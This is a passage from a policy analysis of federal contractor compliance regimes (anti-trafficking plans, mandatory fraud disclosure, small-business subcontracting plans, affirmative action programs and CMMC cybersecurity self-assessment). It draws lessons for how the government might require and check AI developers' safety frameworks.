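| Requirements discussed with the contractor | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 of 12 |
| Plan requested | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 12 |

Nine of the 12 contracts had at least one of two problems. In five, the solicitation did not tell bidders that the winner would have to certify that it had a plan. In eight, officials failed to obtain a certification that was due, or obtained the first one only after award.

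GAO obtained plans for six of the contracts, and four did not contain everything the FAR requires. The weakest came from a USAID contractor. USAID officials said they had received it as part of the company's gender plan, a document the agency requires on how a contractor will promote gender equality. The anti-trafficking section had none of the required elements, only the contractor's certification that it had a plan.

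The other three left out one or more elements, such as the recruitment and wage plan or the procedures for preventing trafficking by subcontractors. The contracting officer had reviewed one of these plans, from a subcontractor, and approved it as complete, even though the review only required comparing it with a short list in the contract.

One of the two plans GAO found complete belonged to the contractor's parent company and did not mention the contract. GAO accepted it, citing OMB's guidance, but State's auditors had marked down similar corporate documents. The two audits' main results are therefore hard to compare. Counting only the basic elements, two of GAO's six plans and five of State's 13 were complete, so the results are closer than they first appear.

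For the remaining six contracts, officials had not asked the contractors for a plan and did not provide one when GAO requested it, so it is unclear whether those contractors had plans or how good any plans were.

For each of the 12 contracts, at least one official considered the risk of trafficking low. Officials gave reasons such as that the workers had passed background checks, were Americans or local citizens, or worked on a secure compound. These are sensible considerations, but a secure compound does little to protect workers from abuse by their own employer. Military investigators confirmed that a food service contractor on US bases in Kuwait had withheld workers' passports, underpaid them, charged them excessive recruitment fees and housed them in substandard conditions between 2015 and 2017.

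Officials were more cautious about construction, where several visited work sites and interviewed workers. Local security problems limited these visits on three of the seven construction contracts, where a written plan would have been most useful. Officials at all four agencies acknowledged that having a contractor's plan would help them hold the contractor to its promises.

The agencies gave their contracting staff little help in identifying risky contracts. In 2019, OMB had encouraged the agencies to analyze their spending for trafficking risk. A group of postgraduate students did the Defense Department's analysis, which covered a few categories with known problems. Homeland Security and State did limited analyses, and USAID did not do the analysis OMB had recommended. At all four agencies, officials who managed the contracts didn't know whether their agency had identified any kind of purchase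 as high risk.

### Whether a general statement counts as a certification

Agencies also disagreed about what a contractor has to sign. Companies that want federal contracts register in the System for Award Management (SAM.gov) and make a set of standard statements there each year. In 2024, these included language on trafficking. If that language is enough, a contracting officer can check the database instead of collecting a certification for each contract.

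When GAO asked, Defense officials considered the SAM.gov statements sufficient for both the pre-award and annual certifications. State officials accepted them only for the pre-award certification, and Homeland Security officials accepted them for neither. USAID officials rejected them for the annual certification and deferred to OMB on the pre-award one.

Under OMB's written guidance, the certifications are specific to a contract, and an OMB official told GAO that the SAM.gov statements were not enough. But when GAO told OMB that agencies interpreted the rule differently, OMB repeated the existing FAR language. GAO recommended that OMB settle the question. OMB suggested making the SAM.gov statements match what the FAR requires, and GAO agreed that removing the trafficking language from the database would be one way to avoid confusion. As of September 2025, according to GAO, OMB was still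 reviewing the recommendation.

The dispute matters because a general statement is weaker evidence of compliance. A company can truthfully declare that it understands a requirement without having met it. In State's audit, all 16 contractors had made the general statement in SAM.gov, but three could not or did not produce a plan.

### Violations that agencies did not refer or record

Congress made referrals of substantiated trafficking allegations mandatory in October 2022, but the debarment offices at all four agencies told GAO that they had received no such referrals on contracts or grants in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

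Reported problems don't always count as referrals. In September 2023, for example, the Army's debarment office learned from a prime contractor that a subcontractor had withheld employees' passports and failed to process their work permits. The Defense Department's Inspector General had received the report and passed it on without a separate investigation. The case didn't count as a referral because the legal duty to refer applies only to allegations that an Inspector General has investigated and substantiated.

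The Army Corps of Engineers learned of other cases on two contracts, through worker surveys or from the contractor. Subcontractors had allegedly withheld pay or a passport, or refused to pay for a worker's trip home. The Inspector General and the Army's criminal investigators declined to investigate because the prime contractors were dealing with the allegations. Corps officials confirmed that one prime contractor had taken corrective action and reported that the other was doing so. On one of the contracts, surveys were still producing new information about possible violations when GAO did its study.

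GAO found in 2021 that the Defense Department's Inspector General had closed 15 trafficking investigations involving contractors between fiscal years 2015 and 2020, but had included only two in the annual reports that were supposed to list them. The Army acted on two of the 15, debarring a subcontractor for about three years and making an agreement with another company that included an independent monitor.

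The Army did not record either case as trafficking in the database that contracting officers must check before larger awards. GAO searched more than 2,500 entries and found none that gave trafficking as the reason. After GAO raised the issue, an Army contracting officer added the information about the agreement, but it appeared under a similarly named company. A contracting officer elsewhere who looked up the right company would have seen that it had an agreement with the Army, but not that trafficking was the reason.

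### Repairs through August 2026

The State Department made the biggest rule change. In May 2023, after its Inspector General's audit, it began requiring bidders on covered contracts to submit their plans with their proposals. Contracting officers or their representatives evaluate the plans against a checklist. The requirement goes beyond the FAR, which lets officers choose whether to ask for a plan.

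The rule applied to one of the State Department's three contracts in the 2024 study, and GAO found that the contracting officer had not obtained the plan with the proposal. The solicitation instead made it due 30 days after award. Officials did not ask for it then because the project was running late, and they received it about seven months after award. The delay might have done little harm, since workers may not have started yet, but by the time the plan arrived the agency could no longer use it to choose between bidders.

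The State Department's Inspector General had also recommended that State train its staff on what the plans must contain and how to use them in monitoring, and it lists that recommendation as implemented. State began reviewing its contract files in March 2024. According to GAO, it had completed an initial review by June 2026 and found continued gaps in compliance. It planned a second review, and a team to assess its whole approach in the last three months of 2026.

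Homeland Security has made the most progress on checking its own files. In fiscal year 2025, it reviewed a selection of contracts at three of its component agencies and found that most met the anti-trafficking requirements, though some lacked the clause or the records of certification. In June 2025, it also gave contracting officers a checklist of risk indicators. An officer who ticks any item should send the contract to a labor adviser for review. As of August 2026, officials reported that there had been no high-risk contracts. That may be true, since the department works mostly inside the United States, but officials would have reported the same thing if officers had rated every contract as low risk, as they did in GAO's sample.

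The Defense Department had done the least of the three by August 2026. It was still evaluating whether a pilot project with construction contracts was feasible, and it planned to review some high-risk contracts for missing clauses and certifications. USAID announced in June 2024 that it would require plans for work in the countries the State Department ranks lowest on trafficking. The administration has since dismantled the agency, and GAO had received no further information by December 2025.

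Two years after the study, GAO had closed only one of its nine recommendations, the one on Homeland Security's file reviews. It considered three others partly addressed and five still open. All four agencies had agreed with the recommendations made to them.

### What the audits cannot show

Most of these results describe only the contracts that auditors examined. The exception is the finding that State's contracts contained the clause, which comes from a statistical sample. GAO's 12 contracts and 14 interviews and State's 16 detailed reviews were too few or too deliberately chosen to represent all federal contracting. The auditors also favored risky countries and industries, where officials might be more careful than usual or have harder jobs. The results therefore don't show that, for example, two-thirds of all federal contracts lack their certifications.

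Still, auditors from three offices, working in different regions and at different agencies, repeatedly found that officials didn't ask for documents and that plans left out required parts. Other contracts probably have the same problems.

None of the audits measured whether the plans reduced trafficking, and no published study appears to have done so. Allegation counts would be a poor measure. GAO notes that victims and witnesses underreport trafficking because it is hidden, so a contractor with a good reporting process might receive more complaints than one with a bad process. Comparing contractors by the completeness of their plans could also mislead, because those with complete plans may differ in size and experience and might treat workers better even without a plan.

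A better study could build on the Army Corps's method. An agency could survey workers on similar contracts about passports, fees, wages and housing, then compare the answers of workers whose contractor had a complete plan with those of workers whose contractor did not. Without such a study, the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the government often failed to ensure that plans existed and were complete.

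### What the record implies for AI safety frameworks

Auditors found more mistakes by agencies than by contractors. Agencies left out the certification provision and failed to collect certifications, ask for plans, or record violations. An AI rule that placed detailed duties on developers could fail in the same way if agencies did not administer it properly.

The steps that software handled worked best. The State Department OIG describes a contract system that stores the current text of each clause and updates it when the wording changes. USAID officials told GAO that their system puts the anti-trafficking clause in every contract but adds the certification provision only when the contract's value and location require it. They thought this extra step might explain why some solicitations lacked the provision.

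Audits also found problems with the clause text beyond the seven USAID awards in Asia and the gaps at Homeland Security. The Defense Department's Inspector General found that Army and Air Force officials in Kuwait had not used a version of the clause that addressed Kuwaiti labor law. Using that version again required an official to recognize that the standard text wasn't enough. The Inspector General recommended that the officials verify corrections to 46 contracts.

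An agency could therefore expect a short, unconditional clause on AI safety to appear in nearly all of its contracts. Contracting officers would be more likely to omit a clause that applied only to some models. The anti-trafficking provision depends on facts that the officer already has, such as the price and the place of work, and it was still missing from five of 12 solicitations. A trigger based on a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it would require facts that the officer usually doesn't have. The government could publish a list of covered models so that the officer only had to look up a name.

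Requesting an AI safety framework would matter less than requesting a trafficking plan, because California already requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks. Evaluating a framework would be much harder than checking a trafficking plan for five elements, and one contracting officer in GAO's sample got that check wrong. In 2024, one person was responsible for the Defense Department's anti-trafficking contracting policy and also handled other subjects. With similar staffing for AI, the government would collect frameworks without evaluating them.

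Contracting officers would probably also underestimate the risk from AI models. If they considered construction work in a high-risk country low risk, they are unlikely to worry about a chatbot that helps employees write memos. The choice of which models to scrutinize should not depend on how risky a purchase looks to the officer making it.

An AI safety mandate could easily repeat the confusion over SAM.gov. A developer could make one general statement each year that it has a safety framework, then release several new models before the next statement. To prevent this, the certification would have to name the model the agency is buying. The framework itself could cover the whole company, as the parent company's trafficking plan did, as long as it applies to the product in the contract.

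Agencies can check compliance by interviewing workers as well as by reading documents. The Army Corps learned about withheld pay and passports partly by asking the workers. An agency could likewise interview a few safety testers at an AI company in private, and it might learn more from them than from the company's framework.

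## Self-disclosure under the business ethics clause

The business ethics clause requires contractors to report certain crimes and false claims, so an agency may learn about misconduct even if it never asks for a contractor's compliance plan. For about two decades before this requirement, self-reporting by defense contractors was voluntary.

### From voluntary codes to a duty

In the mid-1980s, the defense industry faced scandals over fraudulent billing and overpriced spare parts, including a hammer billed at $435. President Reagan appointed a commission on defense management, led by Hewlett-Packard co-founder David Packard. According to one commenter on the later ethics rule, cited in the Federal Register, the commission concluded in June 1986 that self-governance was the most promising way to improve contractors' compliance.

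In 1986, a group of large contractors formed the Defense Industry Initiative on Business Ethics and Conduct. Its members promised to adopt written codes, train their employees, let them report violations without fear of retaliation, and set up procedures for voluntarily disclosing breaches of procurement law. The Pentagon's Inspector General opened a Voluntary Disclosure Program to receive these disclosures.

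The Pentagon also considered making disclosure mandatory in 1986. The proposal failed over concerns about "state action", that a company investigating its employees on government orders becomes an arm of the government, which would give those employees constitutional protections. Richard Cheney, who became defense secretary in 1989, withdrew another proposed rule because he thought codes of conduct had to be voluntary to be meaningful.

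The Justice Department reopened the question of mandatory disclosure in May 2007. It wrote that few companies had accepted the Pentagon's invitation to report suspected fraud, while banks and health care providers already had to report it. The first ethics rule, issued that November, postponed a decision. Of the 43 people and organizations that commented on the follow-up proposal, 17 opposed mandatory disclosure. The Inspectors General strongly supported it. Congress settled most of the argument with the Close the Contractor Fraud Loophole Act in June 2008, and the final rule took effect that December.

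The agencies' best evidence came from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites and had already put a disclosure duty in its contracts. Its Inspector General said companies were reporting more wrongdoing, and reporting it earlier. Contractors complained that the same office had used the duty to investigate employees who left work early. The praise came from the office that ran the program, and even if it was accurate, it didn't show that there was less fraud.

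AI developers have gone from voluntary promises to legal duties much faster than federal contractors did. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in 2023, and in 2025 California made such frameworks mandatory for large developers. In both industries, companies wrote their own promises before lawmakers required something similar.

The defense industry's experience suggests checking what the voluntary documents leave out. In a survey for GAO's *Defense Contracting Integrity* (2009), 55 of 57 major defense contractors reported having a written code of ethics, and almost all had adopted training, but only 34 had a policy of voluntarily disclosing violations to the government. Ten others said they disclosed violations or encouraged disclosure without a policy.

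### When a contractor must disclose

The Federal Acquisition Regulation clause limits the disclosure duty to offenses connected with the award, performance or closeout of a government contract. The first proposal covered any federal crime with such a connection, and commenters asked whether companies would have to report an employee's traffic offense on federal land. In response, the agencies narrowed the crimes to those involving fraud, conflict of interest, bribery or illegal gratuities. The duty also covers violations of the False Claims Act.

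The clause doesn't define "credible evidence." The proposed rule had used "reasonable grounds to believe," which companies feared would make them report every rumor. The Justice Department suggested "credible evidence" after talking with industry. The agencies explained in the Federal Register that the new term sets a higher standard and gives a company time to check an allegation before deciding whether to disclose it. The company must take reasonable steps to determine whether the evidence is credible, but it doesn't have to finish a complex investigation before disclosing.

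Suppose an employee tells the company hotline that a manager has billed an agency for engineers who were on vacation. The call alone might not be credible evidence. If payroll records show that the engineers were away on the billed days, the company probably has credible evidence and should report the matter, even if it doesn't yet know who else was involved. It can continue investigating afterward.

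The clause requires "timely" disclosure but sets no deadline. The agencies considered a fixed period, such as 30 days, but rejected it as arbitrary, partly because it would be hard to say when the period began. GSA, by contrast, set a 72-hour deadline for notice in its clause on large language models.

The company sends its report to the Inspector General of the agency that awarded the contract, with a copy to the contracting officer. If a violation affects several contracts, the company may report to the agency with the largest one. Some companies would have preferred to deal with contracting officers, saying they resolved most such problems quickly. The agencies that wrote the rule chose the Inspector General because that office investigates crimes and contracting officers are not in a position to evaluate them.

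The disclosure duty comes from three places in the rules, with different coverage:

| Source of the duty | Who has it | Which contracts it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic disclosure paragraph of the clause | Every contractor with the clause | The contract containing the clause, and its subcontracts |
| Internal control system | Contractors without the small-business or commercial exemption | Any government contract the company performs, until at least three years after final payment |
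| Suspension and debarment rules | Every contractor, with or without the clause | Any government contract the company performs, until three years after final payment |

The Justice Department recommended the three-year limit because fraud often happens at closeout, and a duty that ended with the contract would not cover it. Three years is also how long contractors must generally keep their records.

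An AI developer selling a commercial service would have the duties in the first and third rows if its contract were large enough for the clause to apply.

### Cooperation, confidentiality and debarment

Contractors that must have an internal control system must also cooperate fully with government investigators. They must provide enough information to identify the nature and extent of the offense and the people responsible, respond promptly and completely to requests for documents, and give investigators access to employees with relevant information. A company need not waive its attorney-client privilege, and employees keep their right against self-incrimination. But the agencies stressed that facts are never privileged, so a company could withhold its lawyer's interview notes but not the fact that a manager had altered time sheets.

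If the company marks its disclosure confidential or proprietary, the government must protect it as far as the law allows. The government won't release the information under the Freedom of Information Act without first notifying the company, but it can share the documents with any executive agency with jurisdiction over the matter. According to GAO, the Pentagon's guide for contractors warned that the Justice Department makes no promises about civil or criminal action in return for a disclosure.

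A company can face suspension or debarment if one of its principals knowingly fails to disclose credible evidence in time. The Federal Acquisition Regulation applies the same penalty to a knowing failure to disclose a significant overpayment. The agencies said "principal" should be interpreted broadly and could include compliance officers and heads of internal audit. If a junior employee hides a crime from management, the company has not knowingly failed to disclose it. One government commenter wanted the rule to also cover what companies should have known, but the agencies refused.

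Another commenter pointed out that this threat is weak because a company that keeps quiet may never get caught, while one that comes forward will probably still be punished for the original offense. The agencies acknowledged that failure to disclose would come up only if the government found the violation on its own. They relied partly on rewards. Disclosure can reduce False Claims Act damages from triple to double the government's loss, and it counts in a company's favor when an official is considering debarment. Even so, a dishonest company will fear the penalty only if it thinks an auditor or an employee might expose it.

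### What the number of disclosures shows

The Pentagon's voluntary program accepted about 40 to 60 disclosures a year in its early years, but only nine in 2008, according to GAO. The mandatory program that replaced it received 41 in its first seven months.

Before the change, industry groups had offered several explanations for the decline. Better ethics programs might be preventing violations, or companies might be taking problems to contracting officers because the voluntary program was slow. The agencies replied that prosecutors were still bringing cases over violations companies had not disclosed. One Inspector General's office said contractors had not reported the vast majority of the contractor crimes it investigated.

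Contractor fraud can hardly have increased several times over within months, so the jump in disclosures after December 2008 must mostly reflect a change in reporting. The jump probably overstates that change, because the older figures cover disclosures accepted by the program and the new one covers disclosures received. Some of the new reports might also have gone to contracting officers under the old system. Still, the mandate seems to have produced information that the Inspector General had not been getting.

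A fact sheet from the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) lists 410 contractor disclosures of fraud, conflicts of interest and bribery. It doesn't state the period they cover, so the number can't be compared with the earlier ones. It also doesn't report outcomes, although the office told GAO in 2009 that it would include them in its reports to Congress. Without them, readers can't tell whether most of the disclosures involved serious bribery or padded time sheets.

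None of these figures measures misconduct. Like trafficking allegations, disclosures can increase because companies get better at finding problems, and lawyers may advise clients to report minor ones to be safe. A better test would be how often senior managers already knew about fraud that the government discovered some other way. If that share fell after 2008, the duty would be working. One commenter asked the Justice Department for similar evidence before the rule took effect, but no such figures appear to be public.

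### Who examines the control system

The agencies said in the Federal Register in 2007 that the government would not review contractors' plans "unless a problem arises." GAO reported in 2009 that several Pentagon offices saw parts of a contractor's ethics program, but none was responsible for checking that the program existed.

Defense Contract Audit Agency auditors, who work at contractors' sites, examined each company's controls for integrity and ethics every three or four years. In July 2009, the agency revised its audit guidance to include the new requirements. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which administers many contracts after award, monitored how companies corrected problems the auditors found. Suspension and debarment officials could examine a program in detail, but usually only after something had gone wrong. The Army and Air Force had approved changes to the programs of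 two of the 57 companies in GAO's survey under agreements with those companies.

When GAO asked who should verify that contractors had set up their programs, some of the management agency's field staff said the task would fit their work, and some said they would need instructions on what to look for. The agency's headquarters thought the auditors should do it.

In May 2011, the FAR Council added the task to the regulation's list of contract administration functions, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented. Officials must now ensure that contractors have implemented the required program, but they could do so by confirming that a company has a code, a hotline and a training course, without learning whether employees trust the hotline or managers act on the calls. GAO's survey didn't test whether the programs worked either, because it relied on what companies said about themselves.

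An AI developer would probably get even less scrutiny. The commercial exemption means it doesn't need the control system, and defense auditors have little reason to visit a company that sells subscriptions at a fixed price. An AI rule would have to name an office to examine developers' internal controls and specify when, such as before award and after any serious incident.

### Protection for employees who report

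Employees can expose violations that their company has decided not to disclose, but they may lose their jobs for it. Under the 2007 rule, a contractor with its own hotline did not have to display the government's fraud hotline poster. GAO warned that this could steer employees away from the government and leave them unprotected. Federal law at the time protected defense contractors' employees who reported to the government, but not those who used a company hotline. Nearly all the companies in the survey had internal hotlines, so almost none would have had to display the poster.

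The Pentagon responded in September 2011 by requiring its contractors to display the government's poster even if they had their own hotlines. Its Inspector General also created a poster explaining employees' rights. In the defense authorization act for 2013, Congress then extended the protection for contractors' employees to cover reports of certain kinds of wrongdoing made to a company official responsible for investigating misconduct.

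The law also protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety," which might help an AI company employee who believes a model is dangerous, but might not help one who reports that managers canceled a biology evaluation. Without the evaluation, the employee may have no evidence of a specific danger, and breaking a voluntary framework isn't necessarily a violation of law. An AI rule that defined departures from a framework as misconduct would also have to protect the employees who report them.

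Anonymity would also be hard to preserve. Thousands of employees at a large construction company might notice a false invoice, but perhaps five people at an AI company ran a particular test on an unreleased model. If one of them calls a hotline about it, the managers can probably guess who called. Legal protection against retaliation would therefore matter more than a promise not to record the caller's name.

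### What an AI developer would disclose

Disclosure under the ethics clause works because Congress has defined the offenses and people inside the company often know about them first. AI developers also know about many problems first, but no one has defined most of the events they would have to report. California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, but their definitions mostly concern harm that has already happened. Three earlier events could trigger a duty to disclose.

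A skipped evaluation is the violation most similar to fraud. If a developer promises in its framework to run a specific test before release, a release date with no matching test results could be credible evidence that it skipped the test.

Unlike the violations that contractors must disclose, crossing a capability threshold isn't misconduct. The developer may have done everything right, and the disclosure would warn the government about the model. The evidence would also be less clear. A model might cross the threshold on one run and fall short on the next, or the developer's staff might disagree with outside testers. Waiting for certainty could delay the warning until after release, so the rule should probably require disclosure when the developer's own planned test gives a positive result, even if the developer intends to repeat the test. The developer could explain its doubts in the report.

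Users regularly find ways around a chatbot's refusals, and a developer that reported every one of these safeguard failures would make the few that mattered hard to find. The agencies that wrote the ethics rule faced a similar problem with overpayments, which are routine in contracting, and they limited the debarment penalty for nondisclosure to significant ones. An AI rule could require disclosure only if a failure gave users repeatable access to a capability that the developer had committed to block in its framework.

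The existing clause would require an AI developer to disclose credible evidence that a false certification about its safety framework had led to a violation of the False Claims Act. A new certification requirement could therefore create a disclosure duty without any new disclosure language, but the duty would cover only false statements, not dangerous test results.

The government would also need to reconsider who receives the reports. Inspectors General know how to investigate a false invoice, but few of their staff could judge whether a biology result was alarming. Reports of crossed thresholds and failed safeguards could go to technical specialists, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. The confidentiality rules would also need to change, because a leaked report describing how to defeat a safeguard could help an attacker.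 The government should limit who sees the details, but it might still need to warn other developers whose models had the same weakness, and the fraud rules have no procedure for that.

The hardest problem is that the ethics clause requires companies to disclose only what they know. That limit is reasonable for fraud, because auditors, competitors and the agency's own payment records can reveal what a company overlooks. For an unreleased AI model, the developer may be the only one able to discover dangers. A developer that ran no tests would have nothing to disclose, so a disclosure duty for AI would have to include a duty to run specified tests.

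## Plans that the government reviews or has independently checked

Under a disclosure duty, the government depends on what a company looks for and decides to report. Three other contracting programs have provided for outside checks. Contracting officers approve large contractors' plans for giving work to small businesses. Until January 2025, the Labor Department reviewed contractors' affirmative action programs. Defense suppliers score their own cybersecurity. Four months before many of them would have had to pass an outside assessment, the Pentagon suspended the requirement.

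### Small business subcontracting plans

Since 1978, Congress has required large contractors to plan for subcontracting to small businesses. The requirement now applies to contracts worth more than $900,000, or $2 million for construction, if the work offers opportunities to subcontract. The company that the agency expects to choose must submit a plan and negotiate it with the contracting officer. If they can't agree, the company is ineligible for the award.

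The clause, FAR 52.219-9, lists 15 required elements. The most important are goals for the percentage of subcontracting money that will go to small businesses and to groups among them, such as veteran-owned firms. The plan must also name the person who will run the program. Once approved, the plan becomes part of the contract, so a contractor that doesn't comply in good faith has committed a material breach. Contractors generally report their progress twice a year.

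A companion clause penalizes contractors that don't make a good-faith effort to meet their plans. Suppose a contractor planned to spend $12 million with small businesses but spent $9 million. If the contracting officer decides that the company did not make a good-faith effort, it owes the $3 million difference as liquidated damages, which are damages the contract fixes in advance. The officer must first give the company a chance to explain. The FAR treats only a willful or intentional failure as a lack of good faith, so a company that tried and fell short owes nothing.

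This program has nearly all the features that the anti-trafficking rules lack. An official must read the plan before award, the goals are numerical, and the contract sets damages for missing them. Congress authorized those damages by statute, which it had not done for the anti-trafficking rules.

Results have been poor even where the government is supposed to review plans. GAO's *Small Business Subcontracting* (2020) examined 26 contracts at the Defense Logistics Agency, GSA, NASA and the Navy. Agencies are supposed to notify the Small Business Administration (SBA) about proposed contracts with small business subcontracting plans so that its representatives can review them. For about half of the contracts, the agencies could not show that they had followed this procedure. After award, they did not ensure that contractors submitted their reports or that the reports were accurate. According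 to HSToday, some contracting officers accepted reports with goals that differed from those in the approved plan and kept no explanation of the difference.

Contracting officers at six agencies told GAO in a later review that they rarely identified contractors that had missed their goals, and so rarely gave them poor ratings. Yet government-wide data show that many contractors reported missing their goals in fiscal year 2022. The officers may have handled contracts that did better than average, but the data aren't broken down by agency, so they can't confirm this. Most of the agencies GAO reviewed did not examine such data at the agency level, so they couldn't confirm it either.

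No audit appears to have counted how often agencies collect the damages, but collections must be rare because officers seldom notice missed goals. GAO's 1995 review, *Small Business*, found contracting staff divided about whether the threat of damages worked. Some thought it encouraged compliance, and others considered the definition of good faith too vague. The FAR now gives examples of good and bad effort, but the officer still has to show that a company failed on purpose.

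An AI rule that required approval before award could have the same problem. The contracting officer would need a specialist's advice on a safety framework, as officers need the SBA's advice on a subcontracting plan. In half of GAO's sample, nobody could prove that the agency had asked the SBA. The purchasing system could block an award until the specialist had recorded an opinion.

A developer could also cite an agency's approval of a weak biology threshold in its defense against a False Claims Act suit. An agency could limit its approval to the framework's completeness and write that limit into the contract.

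The form of these plans is a better precedent for AI vendors than the record of enforcement. A company that sells commercial products can negotiate one plan a year that covers all of its commercial production, including what it sells to private customers. Other agencies must accept that plan while it is in force. The Department of Defense's copy of the clause, *FAR 52.219-9 Small Business Subk Plan*, also describes a master plan, which contains every required element except the goals. Once the government approves a master plan, a contractor can include it in its plans for individual contracts.

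A frontier developer could likewise submit one framework to one expert office, and each contract could add details about the model the agency is buying. The commercial plan also shows that a federal contract can reach a company's private business, which the trafficking and ethics clauses don't do. However, it is a weak precedent for a president acting alone, because Congress created the subcontracting program and companies choose a commercial plan to avoid writing a separate plan for each contract.

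### Affirmative action programs

Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965, barred federal contractors from discriminating and told them to take affirmative action to ensure equal opportunity. The Labor Department's rules required a contractor with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more to write a program for each of its establishments, such as a factory or an office, within 120 days after the contract began. The program compared the share of women and minority workers in each group of jobs with their share of the qualified people available. If there was a shortfall, the company set a placement goal, which could not be a quota, and described the steps it would take to meet it.

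Companies usually kept these programs in their own files. The department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) selected establishments for review and gave each one 30 days to submit its program. Reviewers then compared the program with personnel data and sometimes visited the site to interview managers and employees.

The office was responsible for about 200,000 establishments, according to GAO's *Equal Employment Opportunity* (2016). It reviewed about 2 percent of them each year, a rate of one review per establishment every 50 years on average. GAO reported that about 78 percent of the reviews since 2010 found no violation and about 2 percent found discrimination. Inside Government Contracts' *The GAO Is Not Down with OFCCP* (2016) gives the share with any violation as 17 percent, so most of the violations must have concerned something other than discrimination, such as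 recruitment or recordkeeping. The office presumably closed the remaining 5 percent or so without a finding either way.

GAO attributed the low number of findings, a 17 percent violation rate, to a weak process for choosing whom to review, reliance on voluntary compliance, and a lack of staff training. The office did not choose establishments at random, so the rate can't be used to estimate how many contractors in general followed the rules. GAO also found no reasonable assurance that the office was concentrating on the riskiest contractors.

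According to National Law Review's *OFCCP Report Card*, GAO found that 85 percent of contractors missed the 30-day deadline for submitting their programs. A company that already had its program, as the rules required, could have mailed it within a day. Some of the delay may have come from gathering the personnel data that reviewers wanted at the same time, but some companies probably started writing only when the letter requesting the program arrived.

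In 2022, the office began requiring contractors to certify every year that they had written their affirmative action programs. On January 21, 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14173 revoked the 1965 order, told the office to stop promoting affirmative action immediately, and let contractors keep following the old rules for 90 days. The mandate had lasted 59 years under presidents of both parties.

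Two related mandates survived because Congress had required affirmative action by statute, for people with disabilities in 1973 and for certain veterans in 1974. Contractors must still write affirmative action programs for both groups. The same companies and the same office were involved, so the difference in outcome came from the source of the law. The statutes don't protect requirements that appear only in agency rules, though. In July 2025, the Labor Department proposed to drop a numerical goal for employing people with disabilities from its rules, while the underlying duty remained.

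A later president could revoke a safety-framework mandate that relied on an executive order, and it might not last the 59 years that Executive Order 11246 did. Developers and outside evaluators would also have less reason to invest in meeting the mandate if they expected the next president to revoke it.

### The 110 requirements and the self-score

Defense contractors that handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, must protect it under SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Revision 2, the version now in force, contains 110 requirements, such as restricting systems to authorized users, using multifactor authentication and keeping activity logs. Each company must also have a system security plan that describes the systems holding the information and how they connect to others.

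The Pentagon's scoring method starts at 110 and subtracts one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, depending on how serious the gap is. A company can therefore score below zero, as ILC would have. Assessors use a company's security plan to decide what to inspect, and a company without a plan can't produce a valid score.

For most of the program's history, contractors have assessed their own compliance. After the 2019 audit exposed the weakness of self-assessment, an interim rule in September 2020 required contractors to report their scores. Nobody routinely checked those scores, and later settlements over false cybersecurity claims suggest that some were wrong or missing.

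In 2020, the Defense Department introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which many contractors would have to pass an assessment by an accredited outside firm before they could win certain contracts. In 2021, after a review, the department cut the program's five levels to three and allowed more companies to assess themselves. Implementation was then largely on hold until late 2025 while the department wrote its rules (HSToday, *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*, 2026).

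The final contract rule took effect on November 10, 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025). MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026) gives the schedule that the department planned at that point:

- Phase 1, from November 2025: companies assess themselves at Level 1 or Level 2.
- Phase 2, from November 2026: Level 2 certification for applicable contracts.
- Phase 3, from 2027: Level 3 certification, which government assessors carry out.
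- Phase 4, from 2028: all applicable requirements in every award.

Level 1 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification covers 15 basic requirements, and Level 2 covers 110. A Level 2 self-assessment lasts three years, but the company must affirm its compliance annually or lose its status, according to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. A company that falls short on some of the 110 can receive a conditional status if it lists the gaps, which it must then close within 180 days. An AI rule could similarly give a developer that was late with a test a conditional status and a deadline to finish it.

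### Why the Pentagon suspended outside assessment

On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase 2, citing SBA research and arguing that the cost of certification was driving innovative companies out of defense work. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports the SBA's estimate that outside certification can cost about $593,800 per small firm. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports an estimated cost to small businesses of more than $7 billion.

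Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told a House subcommittee on November 18 that he had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, any fixes and the assessor's fee, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That is close to $40,000 per person. His company would have to spend some of that money even without an outside assessment, because defense contracts already require the controls. Self-scoring had let companies put off that spending, which they now count as part of the cost of certification.

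It is harder to tell whether there were enough assessors. Continuum GRC's *The November 2026 CMMC Deadline and What to Expect* (2026) counted roughly 97 authorized assessment firms for more than 80,000 organizations and described a severe backlog. ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* reports that assessors completed 125 certifications in February but had capacity for 1,496. Both companies sell compliance services and profit when contractors feel hurried. Their accounts can both be true, because ISI says most contractors weren't ready for a real assessment and assessors were spending their time on advice and practice runs.

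On those figures, certifying everyone would have taken more than 50 years at the February pace and about four and a half years at full capacity. Certificates last three years, so assessors would have had to start renewals well before finishing the first round. Contractors might have hurried as the deadline approached, and new assessors might have entered the market, but both would have had to happen quickly to meet the schedule.

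GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), published four months before the suspension, urged the department to address outside factors that could impede the program. The Cyber AB accredits the assessment firms, so its role depends on outside assessment continuing. After the suspension, it defended the program as market-based and the opposite of bureaucracy, though it also supported cutting duplicate paperwork.

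The Pentagon asked contractors for comments and received more than 1,100 responses, DefenseScoop reported. The Pentagon said over half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Responding was voluntary, and companies facing high compliance costs had the most reason to do it, so the result is weak evidence of what contractors as a whole think.

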